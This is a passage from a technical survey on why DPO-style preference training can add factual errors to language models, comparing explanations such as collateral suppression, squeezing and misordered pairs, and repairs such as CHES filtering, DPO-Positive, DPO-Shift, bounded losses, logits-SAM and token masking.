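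Model A shows collateral suppression. The penalty falls on the true year, 1797, and 1798 gains about four fifths of the probability that 1797 loses and becomes the most likely answer. In model B, the penalty falls on a wrong year, 1792, as the developer intended, but the true year still becomes less likely. Because 1792 has little probability to lose, most of the gain for 1798 comes from the other two years. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also traces the problem to rejected responses that are already very unlikely.

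Squeezing can also make a model more accurate. If model B had assigned a probability of 0.60 to 1797, the true year, instead of 1798, the penalty on 1792 would have raised that probability to 0.71. Squeezing strengthens the most probable remaining candidate, so it adds a falsehood only where that candidate is false.

### Squeezing during DPO

The calculation leaves out the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, as 1818 and 1831 do, their effects on all other logits cancel. Razin and colleagues proved that in this linear setting the preferred response never becomes less likely, so squeezing alone can't explain likelihood displacement.

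Ren accepts that the effect cancels within one such step but argues that it builds up after the responses diverge, where the preceding texts differ. A toy model with 16 tokens and random training sequences supports this. Training on chosen sequences alone made its predictions flatter, while training on chosen and rejected sequences of equal length made them more peaked.

The main experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren trained them on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. After ten epochs of SFT, DPO lowered most of these log-probabilities much faster than further SFT did at the same learning rate. Even ungrammatical text that had never appeared in training lost probability quickly. One sequence gained probability. Ren built it by taking the model's most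 likely token at each position of the chosen response.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar shift towards a non-preferred output that was already likely after SFT. The chosen responses also gained probability in that run, so such a gain doesn't rule out squeezing.

These results are good evidence that DPO can concentrate probability on tokens the model already favours, but much weaker evidence that this causes hallucinations, because Ren measured log-probabilities and did not count false statements. The visible problem was repetition, and one model thanked the user repeatedly.

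Ren also included the rejected responses in SFT so that they were more likely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the baseline in 47 percent of comparisons before DPO and 69 percent after four epochs of DPO. This suggests that reducing the squeeze made answers more helpful, but ChatGPT was instructed to judge helpfulness, not truth.

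### Facts from another question's answer

The hallucination evidence in this work comes from SFT, which uses no rejected responses. Ren gave the model one training question and measured the log-probability of the correct answer to a different training question. This log-probability rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the right answer to the given question. The log-probability of preferred answers to test questions rose at first and then fell.

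The proposed explanation is that training makes a model more likely to answer a question with the training answer to a different question, for two reasons. That answer is similar to the right one, and the model was also trained on it after its own question. The second effect is stronger when the two questions are alike. In an example Ren takes from other researchers, a model asked for code to compute an F1 score calls a function named "fscore", which doesn't exist in the library it imports but may have appeared in informal posts about the topic.

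Ren and Sutherland rightly call this explanation hypothetical. Their experiment shows that whole answers become more likely after the wrong question, but not that the model uses facts from those answers there. The explanation is also an alternative to collateral suppression, since the increase in likelihood comes from the answers that training favours. The mix-ups between people in Qwen's AToKE answers after style-debiased DPO would fit this explanation.

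### Falsehoods in rewarded answers

Training can also raise the probability of a false statement directly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies this in GRPO, where the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A model may reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer correctly. The reward raises the probability of the whole text, including the sentence about Arizona.

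They trained six Qwen3 and Olmo models on 3,609 questions each from QuALITY and TriviaQA. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. The memorisation score is the rate at which later checkpoints pick the false statement, minus the rate just before the update that rewarded it.

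The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for rewarded falsehoods and 0.17 for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. Several further results help to identify this cause:

- The log-probability of the false statements jumped at the first checkpoint after the update and stayed high.
- Models memorised statements that they had retracted almost as strongly as the others. The difference was at most 0.18 points in any model.
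- When "None of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the update. False statements from untrained questions showed no consistent change.
- A small penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

Memorisation was also stronger for hard questions. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a rare correct answer gets a larger weight. In a group of eight attempts, a correct answer has a weight of 2.65 if it is the only one, but 0.38 if seven are correct.

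This is strong evidence that training on these questions made the false statements easier to recall, but the two sets differ both in whether training rewarded the falsehood and in whether the model trained on the question at all. False statements from failed attempts at the same questions would be a closer control. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a multiple-choice test doesn't establish that the model would state the falsehood unprompted. In DPO, the equivalent of a rewarded falsehood is a false sentence that appears only in the chosen response, where each token has a net coefficient of +1. How strongly DPO makes a model memorise such sentences is a separate question.

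### Pairs that prefer a confident falsehood

Annotators sometimes prefer a false response to a correct one. For example, an annotator might choose a polished answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia over the single word "Canberra". DPO then raises the probability of the false answer and lowers that of the correct one.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a method called F-DPO to correct this. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses in a large preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. The team also had a language model insert plausible errors into factual responses, and ended up with 45,000 pairs. F-DPO makes two changes:

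1. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them.
2. If the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, it subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from the margin, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(m-\lambda))$.

The main experiments used $\lambda=100$. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales the push would start at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and would not fall to 0.5 until the margin reached 100.

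The table gives hallucination rates in percent, meaning the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10:

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | Changed margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
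| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

In the four models other than Qwen3-8B, plain DPO raised hallucination rates, and swapping the misordered pairs brought the rates back to about the starting level or below. This is good evidence that misordered pairs caused much of the increase. The Qwen3-8B result is the most striking, but it does little to explain why DPO adds hallucinations, because plain DPO reduced them in that model. Swapping the pairs lowered the rate by only another 2.2 points, and most of the improvement came from the changed margin.

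Swapping the responses in a misordered pair stops training from making the falsehood more likely and the true answer less likely. Because swapping removes both effects at once, it doesn't show which one does the damage, and part of the benefit could come from no longer suppressing the true answer.

The changed margin is evidence against a simple version of the suppression theory. Compared with plain DPO, it pushes hallucinated rejected responses down harder and for longer, including any true content in them, yet hallucinations fell in all five models. Training also pushes chosen responses up, which may have protected the true content they share with the rejected ones.

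GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. However, its scores correlated well (0.8) with those of human annotators on a sample. The paper also lists identical results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B on three measures when only the margin is changed, so one row may be a copying error.

### Facts that are new to the model

Training on a true chosen response can still cause errors on other facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on 8,000 facts that a model already knew and 8,000 that were new to it. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. A control run on known facts alone ended at 95.8 percent. The runs differed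 in whether they included new facts, so the comparison is good evidence that learning them caused the drop.

The damage depended on how closely the new names resembled familiar ones. The team taught the model invented facts about places, such as that "Bergadena" is in Greece, and the model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Training on a million of these facts lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". When the team used 10,000 facts and added two intermediate kinds of name, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in order of increasing similarity to familiar names.

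Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating factual recall as a memory that matches each subject's internal representation to an answer. Learning answer $a$ for a new subject $j$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for a stored subject $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $k$ is a subject's representation, $u$ is an answer's output vector, $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's prediction, and $\eta$ is the step size. The last factor is large for Bergadena and Milan and small for a random identifier and Milan. A penalty has the same form with the opposite sign, so suppressing a fact about one author should disturb facts about similar authors too, although these experiments did not include penalties.

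The study covers SFT, but chosen responses from a stronger model or a human expert often contain facts that the trained model doesn't know. Errors from this source would appear in facts absent from the rejected responses, and would persist in a run that trains on the chosen responses alone. They may also be reversible, since Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some errors reflect weaker recall rather than erased knowledge. Adding a penalty for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

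### Too little change

Factual errors that remain after training are easy to mistake for new ones. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama chat models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, with the biography containing fewer errors as the preferred response in each pair. With DPO, the factual accuracy of Llama 2's biographies rose from 82.1 to 87.4 percent, but its accuracy on open-ended questions about other topics rose only from 60.4 to 62.4 percent.

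To find out why, they fed each trained model's answers back to the original model and counted the tokens whose rank had changed. Open-ended questions had fewer than a third as many of these tokens as biographies. They concluded that the gains were weak mainly because training had changed the model too little, not because it had taught the model something harmful. Their remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single facts on which the model contradicts itself. It improved the average score by 3.45 percent.

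The conclusion fits small gains better than large losses. On questions with a false premise, DPO lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 82.9 to 56.0 percent, so the model's behaviour on those questions must have changed substantially. The token comparison can't explain that drop because it covered only biographies and open-ended questions.

### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test of collateral suppression is to retrain the model with the correct spans of rejected responses left in the text it reads but excluded from those responses' score. If the new errors disappear, the penalty on those spans probably caused them. The Mask-DPO method builds on this idea of excluding correct spans from the score.

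Removing tokens also weakens the total downward push on rejected responses, so a second run should remove the same number of rejected tokens that state no facts. The results are easiest to interpret for facts that appear only in rejected responses. If a fact appears in both responses, removing it from the rejected one leaves the upward push from the chosen one, which could improve recall by itself. Each comparison should use the same data order and several random seeds.

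More than one cause can operate in the same run, so a developer may need several of these tests:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers replace true facts that appeared in rejected responses, while similar facts outside the data hold steady | Collateral suppression | Retrain with the correct rejected spans removed, and compare with removing equally many other rejected tokens |
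| The model's earlier favourites gain probability across unrelated prompts, and phrases repeat | Squeezing | Retrain with the penalty switched off once a rejected response is very unlikely |
| A false statement from a chosen or rewarded response becomes more likely | Reinforced falsehood | Correct or remove that statement and retrain |
| Polished wrong answers replace plain correct ones, and many chosen responses are less accurate than the rejected ones | Misordered pairs | Swap those pairs and retrain; drop them in another run to see whether removing the bad label is enough |
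| Details from one training answer appear in answers to similar questions | Mixing between chosen answers | Remove the source answer and retrain |
| Errors affect known subjects that resemble newly taught ones, even if no rejected response mentions them | New facts in chosen responses | Retrain with only chosen facts that the model already knew |
| Old errors remain on unfamiliar topics, and few tokens change rank there | Too little change | Add pairs about single facts from those topics and test on other facts |

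## Repairing pairs and keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest repairs change which pairs go into training or how the loss treats each response as a whole, without treating individual tokens differently. Most aim to keep the chosen response from losing probability, but they can achieve this without protecting true content in the rejected response.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will make the chosen response less likely. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal representations at every position of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

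$$\text{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely if $\langle u_c,u_r\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert u_c\rVert^2$. With $H_c=(2,1)$, a rejected response with $H_r=(3,1)$ scores 7 − 5 = 2, and one with $H_r=(1,-1)$ scores 1 − 5 = −4. In the full theory, each product of two representations has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to one, so the score needs only one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

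They tested the score by picking groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five points in its range and training a model with DPO on each group. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

High-scoring pairs often have a long rejected response, because nearly all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore replace the sums $H_c$ and $H_r$ with averages over tokens when filtering.

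### The refusal experiment

Their main experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates dropped similarly on the test prompts. When both answers in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also make the chosen one less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to compliance.

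Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, which prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15 percent of pairs worked as well, though refusal rates fell again above that share.

The filter removed pairs with similar texts, but it also selected pairs whose labels trained the model to refuse, because most low-scoring pairs contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, also lowered refusal rates. A developer who repeats the experiment should also train on a random subset of the same size, because training on fewer pairs may itself limit how far a model drifts.

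The size of the drop also varies. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used the same setup with Gemma-2B-IT and the same starting rate of 80.5 percent. After one epoch of DPO, the rate fell to 77.0 percent, a much smaller drop. Filtering out half of the pairs by CHES raised it to 84.6 percent.

### What a similarity filter discards

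A CHES filter would probably drop the Frankenstein pair. Two identical responses score zero, and if the averaged representations have similar lengths for all responses, no pair can score much higher. The two Frankenstein texts differ only in a date, so their score should be close to zero, well above the negative scores that the filter keeps. Yet this pair isolates the mistake better than two unrelated answers would.

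Filtering also leaves dissimilar pairs, which share less content, so more of the true statements in the rejected responses have no counterpart in the chosen ones to offset the penalty. A filter can therefore keep the chosen responses likely while exposing more true content to suppression. The refusal experiment did not test recall, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Other developers filter by rated quality. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes keeping pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better" and discarding those with similar responses. If similarity there refers to the ratings, a pair whose responses differ only by one serious factual error could pass this filter but would fail a CHES filter.

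*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and instead changes how training uses them. It reports that computing CHES scores for UltraFeedback took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, which is little compute compared with most training runs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a separate method to pairs with a small margin. Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse pairs whose rejected response is correct, and F-DPO swaps mislabelled pairs. Both approaches also keep the data, but they need a judgement of the facts.

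### How much the rejected response matters

If the choice of rejected response makes little difference, a developer can replace a mostly correct one with a worse one and lose almost no performance. Pan and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The results below are for UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs.

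| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the quality of the rejected one. This is clearly true on AlpacaEval, where changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. The gap is smaller on the two tests that depend more on knowledge, MMLU (3.4 points against 2.3) and TruthfulQA (6.1 against 3.5).

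When the chosen response was always the best one, MMLU scores fell steadily as the rejected response improved. Collateral suppression would produce this pattern, since a better rejected response usually contains more correct content, but so would the weaker contrast between the two responses. The pattern did not appear on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, where MMLU stayed between 62.6 and 62.8. In another comparison, changing the quality gap by swapping only the rejected responses moved MMLU by 0.2 points. These results justify trying the worst available response as the rejected one, but they are weak evidence that near-correct rejected responses cause models to lose knowledge.

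Another option is to drop the rejected responses. Further SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, almost as high as DPO with the best and worst responses. But it scored only 61.6 on MMLU and 57.1 on TruthfulQA, so the contrast with bad answers seems to have helped on those two benchmarks.

### Adding a likelihood term

The remaining repairs change the loss. We can test them on content found only in the rejected response by adding the true sentence "Her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft" to the rejected Frankenstein text. Under plain DPO, that sentence's tokens have a coefficient of −1, the same as "1831".

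The most common change is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response, also called a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The extra push on each chosen token is $\alpha/|y_c|$. For a 20-token response this is 0.05, as much as DPO's own push at the start of training, and for a 200-token response it is 0.005. It doesn't fade as the margin grows, so its share of the total push increases over the run.

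They tested the loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the pairs set correct answers against incorrect ones:

| Training on the first round of data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

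Plain DPO made the chosen responses less likely, while DPO with the extra term made them more likely. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected responses almost as much as that of the chosen ones, which may explain why it did worse than the combination. Three more rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6 percent.

This is good evidence that the term helps on mathematics, where the chosen solutions probably repeat many of the valid steps in the rejected ones. The gain doesn't always appear in other tests. In *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.9 percent on GSM8K with the term and 27.5 percent without it.

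The Llama 3 developers gave the likelihood term a coefficient of 0.2 to keep the desired formatting and stop chosen responses from losing probability. Coefficients are comparable only if the implementations scale the term in the same way. Cho and colleagues warn that with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the likelihood term's push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's. This holds for their formula, which uses the total log-probability, but not for Pang and colleagues' formula, which averages over tokens.

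On the test pair, the term supports the statement that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, and her birth year when it follows the correct date. It doesn't directly protect the Wollstonecraft sentence, because that sentence is not in the chosen response and its coefficient is still −1. The term can also make the margin grow sooner, which would end the penalty on that sentence earlier, but it would do the same for "1831". In Yuan's run, the term kept chosen responses likely but accuracy at sorting queries fell by 30 points, which shows that skills outside the chosen responses can still suffer.

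### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive intervenes only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Cho and colleagues give its formula. In terms of the log-ratio $g$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m-\lambda\max(0,\,-g(y_c))\big]\Big)$$

While the chosen response is at or above its starting probability, the loss is the same as in plain DPO. When the response falls below that probability, the coefficient on each chosen token after the shared opening rises from 1 to $1+\lambda$, and the coefficient on each token in the shared opening rises from 0 to $\lambda$.

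Pal and colleagues motivated the method with controlled experiments in which training on pairs that differ in only a few tokens made the chosen response less likely. This result fits the analysis of later shared content. It seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that edit distance doesn't predict displacement, but that finding is weak evidence about almost identical pairs, which are probably rare in a dataset like UltraFeedback.

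A large $\lambda$ can make the mistake more likely too, until the chosen response recovers. In the earlier example, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, setting $\lambda=5$ changes the chosen response by +19 and the rejected one by +21.

The method can also miss damage within the chosen response, because it checks only the total log-probability. If "1818" gains 3 in log-probability and "1797" loses 3, the penalty never applies. The method also doesn't directly protect the Wollstonecraft sentence. Cho and colleagues add that driving the rejected response's probability to zero can still minimize the loss. In their small simulation, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it.

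### Weakening or bounding the rejected term

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-f\,g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

They show that after one step, the chosen response's log-probability is higher than under plain DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle u_c,u_r\rangle$. The inner product was positive for 71.4 percent of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so the change usually helps the chosen response. But the margin is smaller, and the model ranks fewer pairs correctly as $f$ decreases.

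Over a full run, the small reduction at $f=0.95$ left an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses, compared with 19.0 after plain DPO. That corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. The results were less clear on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10. The Llama model scored 6.51 with plain DPO, 6.74 with $f=0.9$, 6.44 with $f=0.95$ and 6.12 with $f=0.5$. For a Qwen model, no fixed factor beat plain DPO, but raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 did. Setting $f=1.05$ made the Llama model produce unreadable text.

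In the test pair, $f=0.95$ changes the coefficient of the Wollstonecraft sentence from −1 to −0.95. This protects the sentence directly but only slightly, and the coefficient of "1831" changes by the same amount. Setting $f=0.5$ would protect the sentence substantially, but models at that setting scored clearly worse on MT-Bench.

Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. Their bounded loss replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

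$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(y_c)-\log\big(\lambda e^{g(y_r)}+1-\lambda\big)\big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the rejected response can contribute at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the quantity in square brackets, however unlikely it becomes. Any further gain has to come from the chosen response. Each rejected token's coefficient is $-w$, where

$$w=\frac{\lambda e^{g(y_r)}}{\lambda e^{g(y_r)}+1-\lambda}$$

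This weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 once the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by 2, and to below 0.01 once it has dropped by 5.

The bound also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, $g(y_c)$ can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee assumes a single pair, whereas in a real dataset the average loss can improve while the loss on some pairs gets worse.

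Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and on GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded loss | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The bounded loss did best in every column, but each figure comes from one run and the differences are only a few points. Neither benchmark tests recall of facts in rejected responses.

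The bounded loss gives the Wollstonecraft sentence the most protection of these losses at their recommended settings. It halves the direct penalty at the start and almost removes it once the whole response has become unlikely. But it can't limit this reduction to particular tokens. If the response lost those 2 points on the true sentence, the penalty on "1831" weakens before the model has learned the correction. Later training also resembles SFT on the chosen response, so it keeps raising the probability of any false statement in that response.

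Pipano and colleagues offer a related option, the SquaredPO loss. Their theory links displacement to the function that a loss uses to penalise distance from the reference model. They predict less displacement the closer this function's minimum is to the response's reference probability. The minimum is at about 37 percent of that probability for DPO and at 100 percent for SquaredPO.

### Sharpness-aware training

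Luo and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change how training computes its gradient. They adapt sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Their version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer $W$, which turns internal representations into logits. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$.
2. Move $W$ a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, to $W+\rho\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}/\lVert\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\rVert$.
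3. Compute the gradient there and use it to update the original parameters.

This could help because a token's logit gradient shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Moving towards a higher loss tends to make rejected tokens more likely and chosen tokens less likely, so the rejected tokens get a weaker push down and the chosen ones a stronger push up. Luo and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the method slows the fall of a penalised token and limits the squeezing effect, the growth of that token's strongest competitor. Their analysis, like Ren and Sutherland's, assumes that only the last layer learns, so it covers squeezing but not displacement as a whole.

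In experiments on a dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers beat the human-preferred ones in 60.5 percent of comparisons, up from 56.4 percent with plain DPO. A Mistral model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 19.0 to 23.1 percent. Training took only 2 to 3 percent longer. The distance $\rho$ needs tuning. A value of $10^{-4}$ worked best on the dialogue data, while $10^{-2}$ lowered the win rate against the starting model from 70.5 to 65.5 percent.

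Luo and colleagues also combined the method with CHES filtering in the refusal experiment:

| Gemma-2B-IT | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 72.3 |
| DPO | 77.0 | 70.8 |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs | 84.6 | 78.5 |
| Both | 93.2 | 87.7 |

The test percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, so DPO and the untrained model differ by a single prompt. The gain from combining the two repairs is more convincing because it is large on both sets.

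For the Wollstonecraft sentence, logits-SAM should soften the penalty without removing it. It also softens the penalty on "1831", because it adjusts tokens by their gradients, not by whether they are true.

### Choosing a repair

The table shows the direct push on each part of the test pair as a multiple of plain DPO's push, calculated at the start of training with $\beta=0.1$. The likelihood term has $\alpha=0.2$ and is averaged over a 20-token chosen response.

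| Repair | 1818 | Shared opening | 1831 and the Wollstonecraft sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Likelihood term | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1 |
| DPO-Positive, chosen response below its starting probability | 1 + λ | λ | −1 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | +1 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| Bounded loss, $\lambda=0.5$, at the start | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bounded loss, after the rejected response has lost 2 | +1 | +0.88 | −0.12 |

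It is best to start with the data. If many pairs contain two answers of the same kind, such as two refusals, a developer should remove those pairs or replace the rejected response with a clearly worse one. The developer should also keep pairs whose responses differ by one factual error, whatever their CHES score.

Adding a small likelihood term is a sensible next step when chosen responses lose probability and accuracy also falls, especially in mathematics. It suits chosen responses that someone has checked, because it also reinforces their errors and any facts that are new to the model. DPO-Positive is a milder choice for a developer who wants to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling without constantly pushing it up. DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.9 to 0.95 is easy to add and needs no extra loss term. Logits-SAM works alongside other repairs but adds one more setting to tune.

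None of these methods can be relied on to improve benchmark scores. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. A better way to choose between the methods is to test recall of facts from the rejected responses.

If that test shows that the model gets worse mainly on facts that occur only in rejected responses, the bounded loss is the most promising of these repairs. But all of these losses give "1831" and the Wollstonecraft sentence the same coefficient, which is why the two share a column in the table. Correcting the date without making the true sentence less likely requires a loss that treats them differently.

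## Masking correct sentences and common tokens

A mask removes selected tokens from the preference score but leaves them in the text the model reads, so it can separate "1831" from the true sentence about Mary Wollstonecraft. How well a mask protects true content depends on which tokens it removes. Developers have selected tokens by their role in the chat format, by whether the sentence containing them is true, and by how common they are. One method learns during training which tokens to remove.

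### What a mask removes and what it leaves

Give each token a mask value $M$, which is one to keep the token's term in the score and zero to remove it. The margin becomes

$$m_M=\sum_k M_{c,k}\,g_{c,k}-\sum_k M_{r,k}\,g_{r,k}$$

where $g_{c,k}$ and $g_{r,k}$ are the log-ratios of the tokens at position $k$ in the chosen and rejected responses. A masked token has a coefficient of zero, so the loss doesn't push its log-probability up or down directly.

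A masked token stays in the context that the model uses to predict later tokens. If a developer masks "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein." in the rejected response, that sentence still comes before "It was first published in". Deleting the sentence would leave "It" with nothing to refer to, and the model would then be trained on text in a context that rarely occurs.

Masked tokens can still lose probability because training on the other tokens updates the same parameters. An opening that both responses share can lose probability in the same way. A masked word also remains in the vocabulary, so its probability changes at positions where the loss scores a different token.

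Masking some tokens also changes the push on the rest. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* splits the margin into a part $k$ from the kept tokens and a part $h$ from the masked ones. The factor that scales every push is $\sigma(-\beta(k+h))$ in plain DPO and $\sigma(-\beta k)$ with the mask. If $\beta=0.1$ and both parts have reached 10, the factor is 0.12 without the mask and 0.27 with it, so each remaining token gets more than twice the push, including tokens in any true statement left unmasked.

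### Header and end-of-response tokens

The Llama 3 developers masked the special tokens that open and close each message, in both the chosen and rejected responses. They had found that including these tokens in the loss could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. They think this happens because the tokens occur in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

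This explanation fits the end-of-response token. It occurs in every complete response but follows different text in the chosen and rejected ones, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability don't have to cancel. Changes in that probability are also unusually easy to notice. If the probability of stopping after a finished answer falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the model continues in 40 percent of cases, often by repeating itself. If the probability rises in the middle of an answer, the answer breaks off. Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded this token after their reversed pairs led to endless repetition.

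The explanation doesn't apply to the header that opens a response. The chosen and rejected responses have the same text before that header, so plain DPO's pushes to raise and lower its probability already cancel. Masking headers directly affects only later ones, which occur because a Llama 3 response can contain several messages, such as a tool call followed by an answer.

The developers report what they observed but don't compare runs with and without the mask. The mask is still a sensible default because a program can find these tokens by their ID numbers, without an extra model. It doesn't stop training from suppressing correct facts in rejected responses.

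### Labelling each sentence for truth

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, aim directly at true content in rejected responses. Their method has five steps:

1. The model that will be trained writes 32 answers to each question.
2. An annotator model checks each sentence against a reference document and labels it correct or incorrect.
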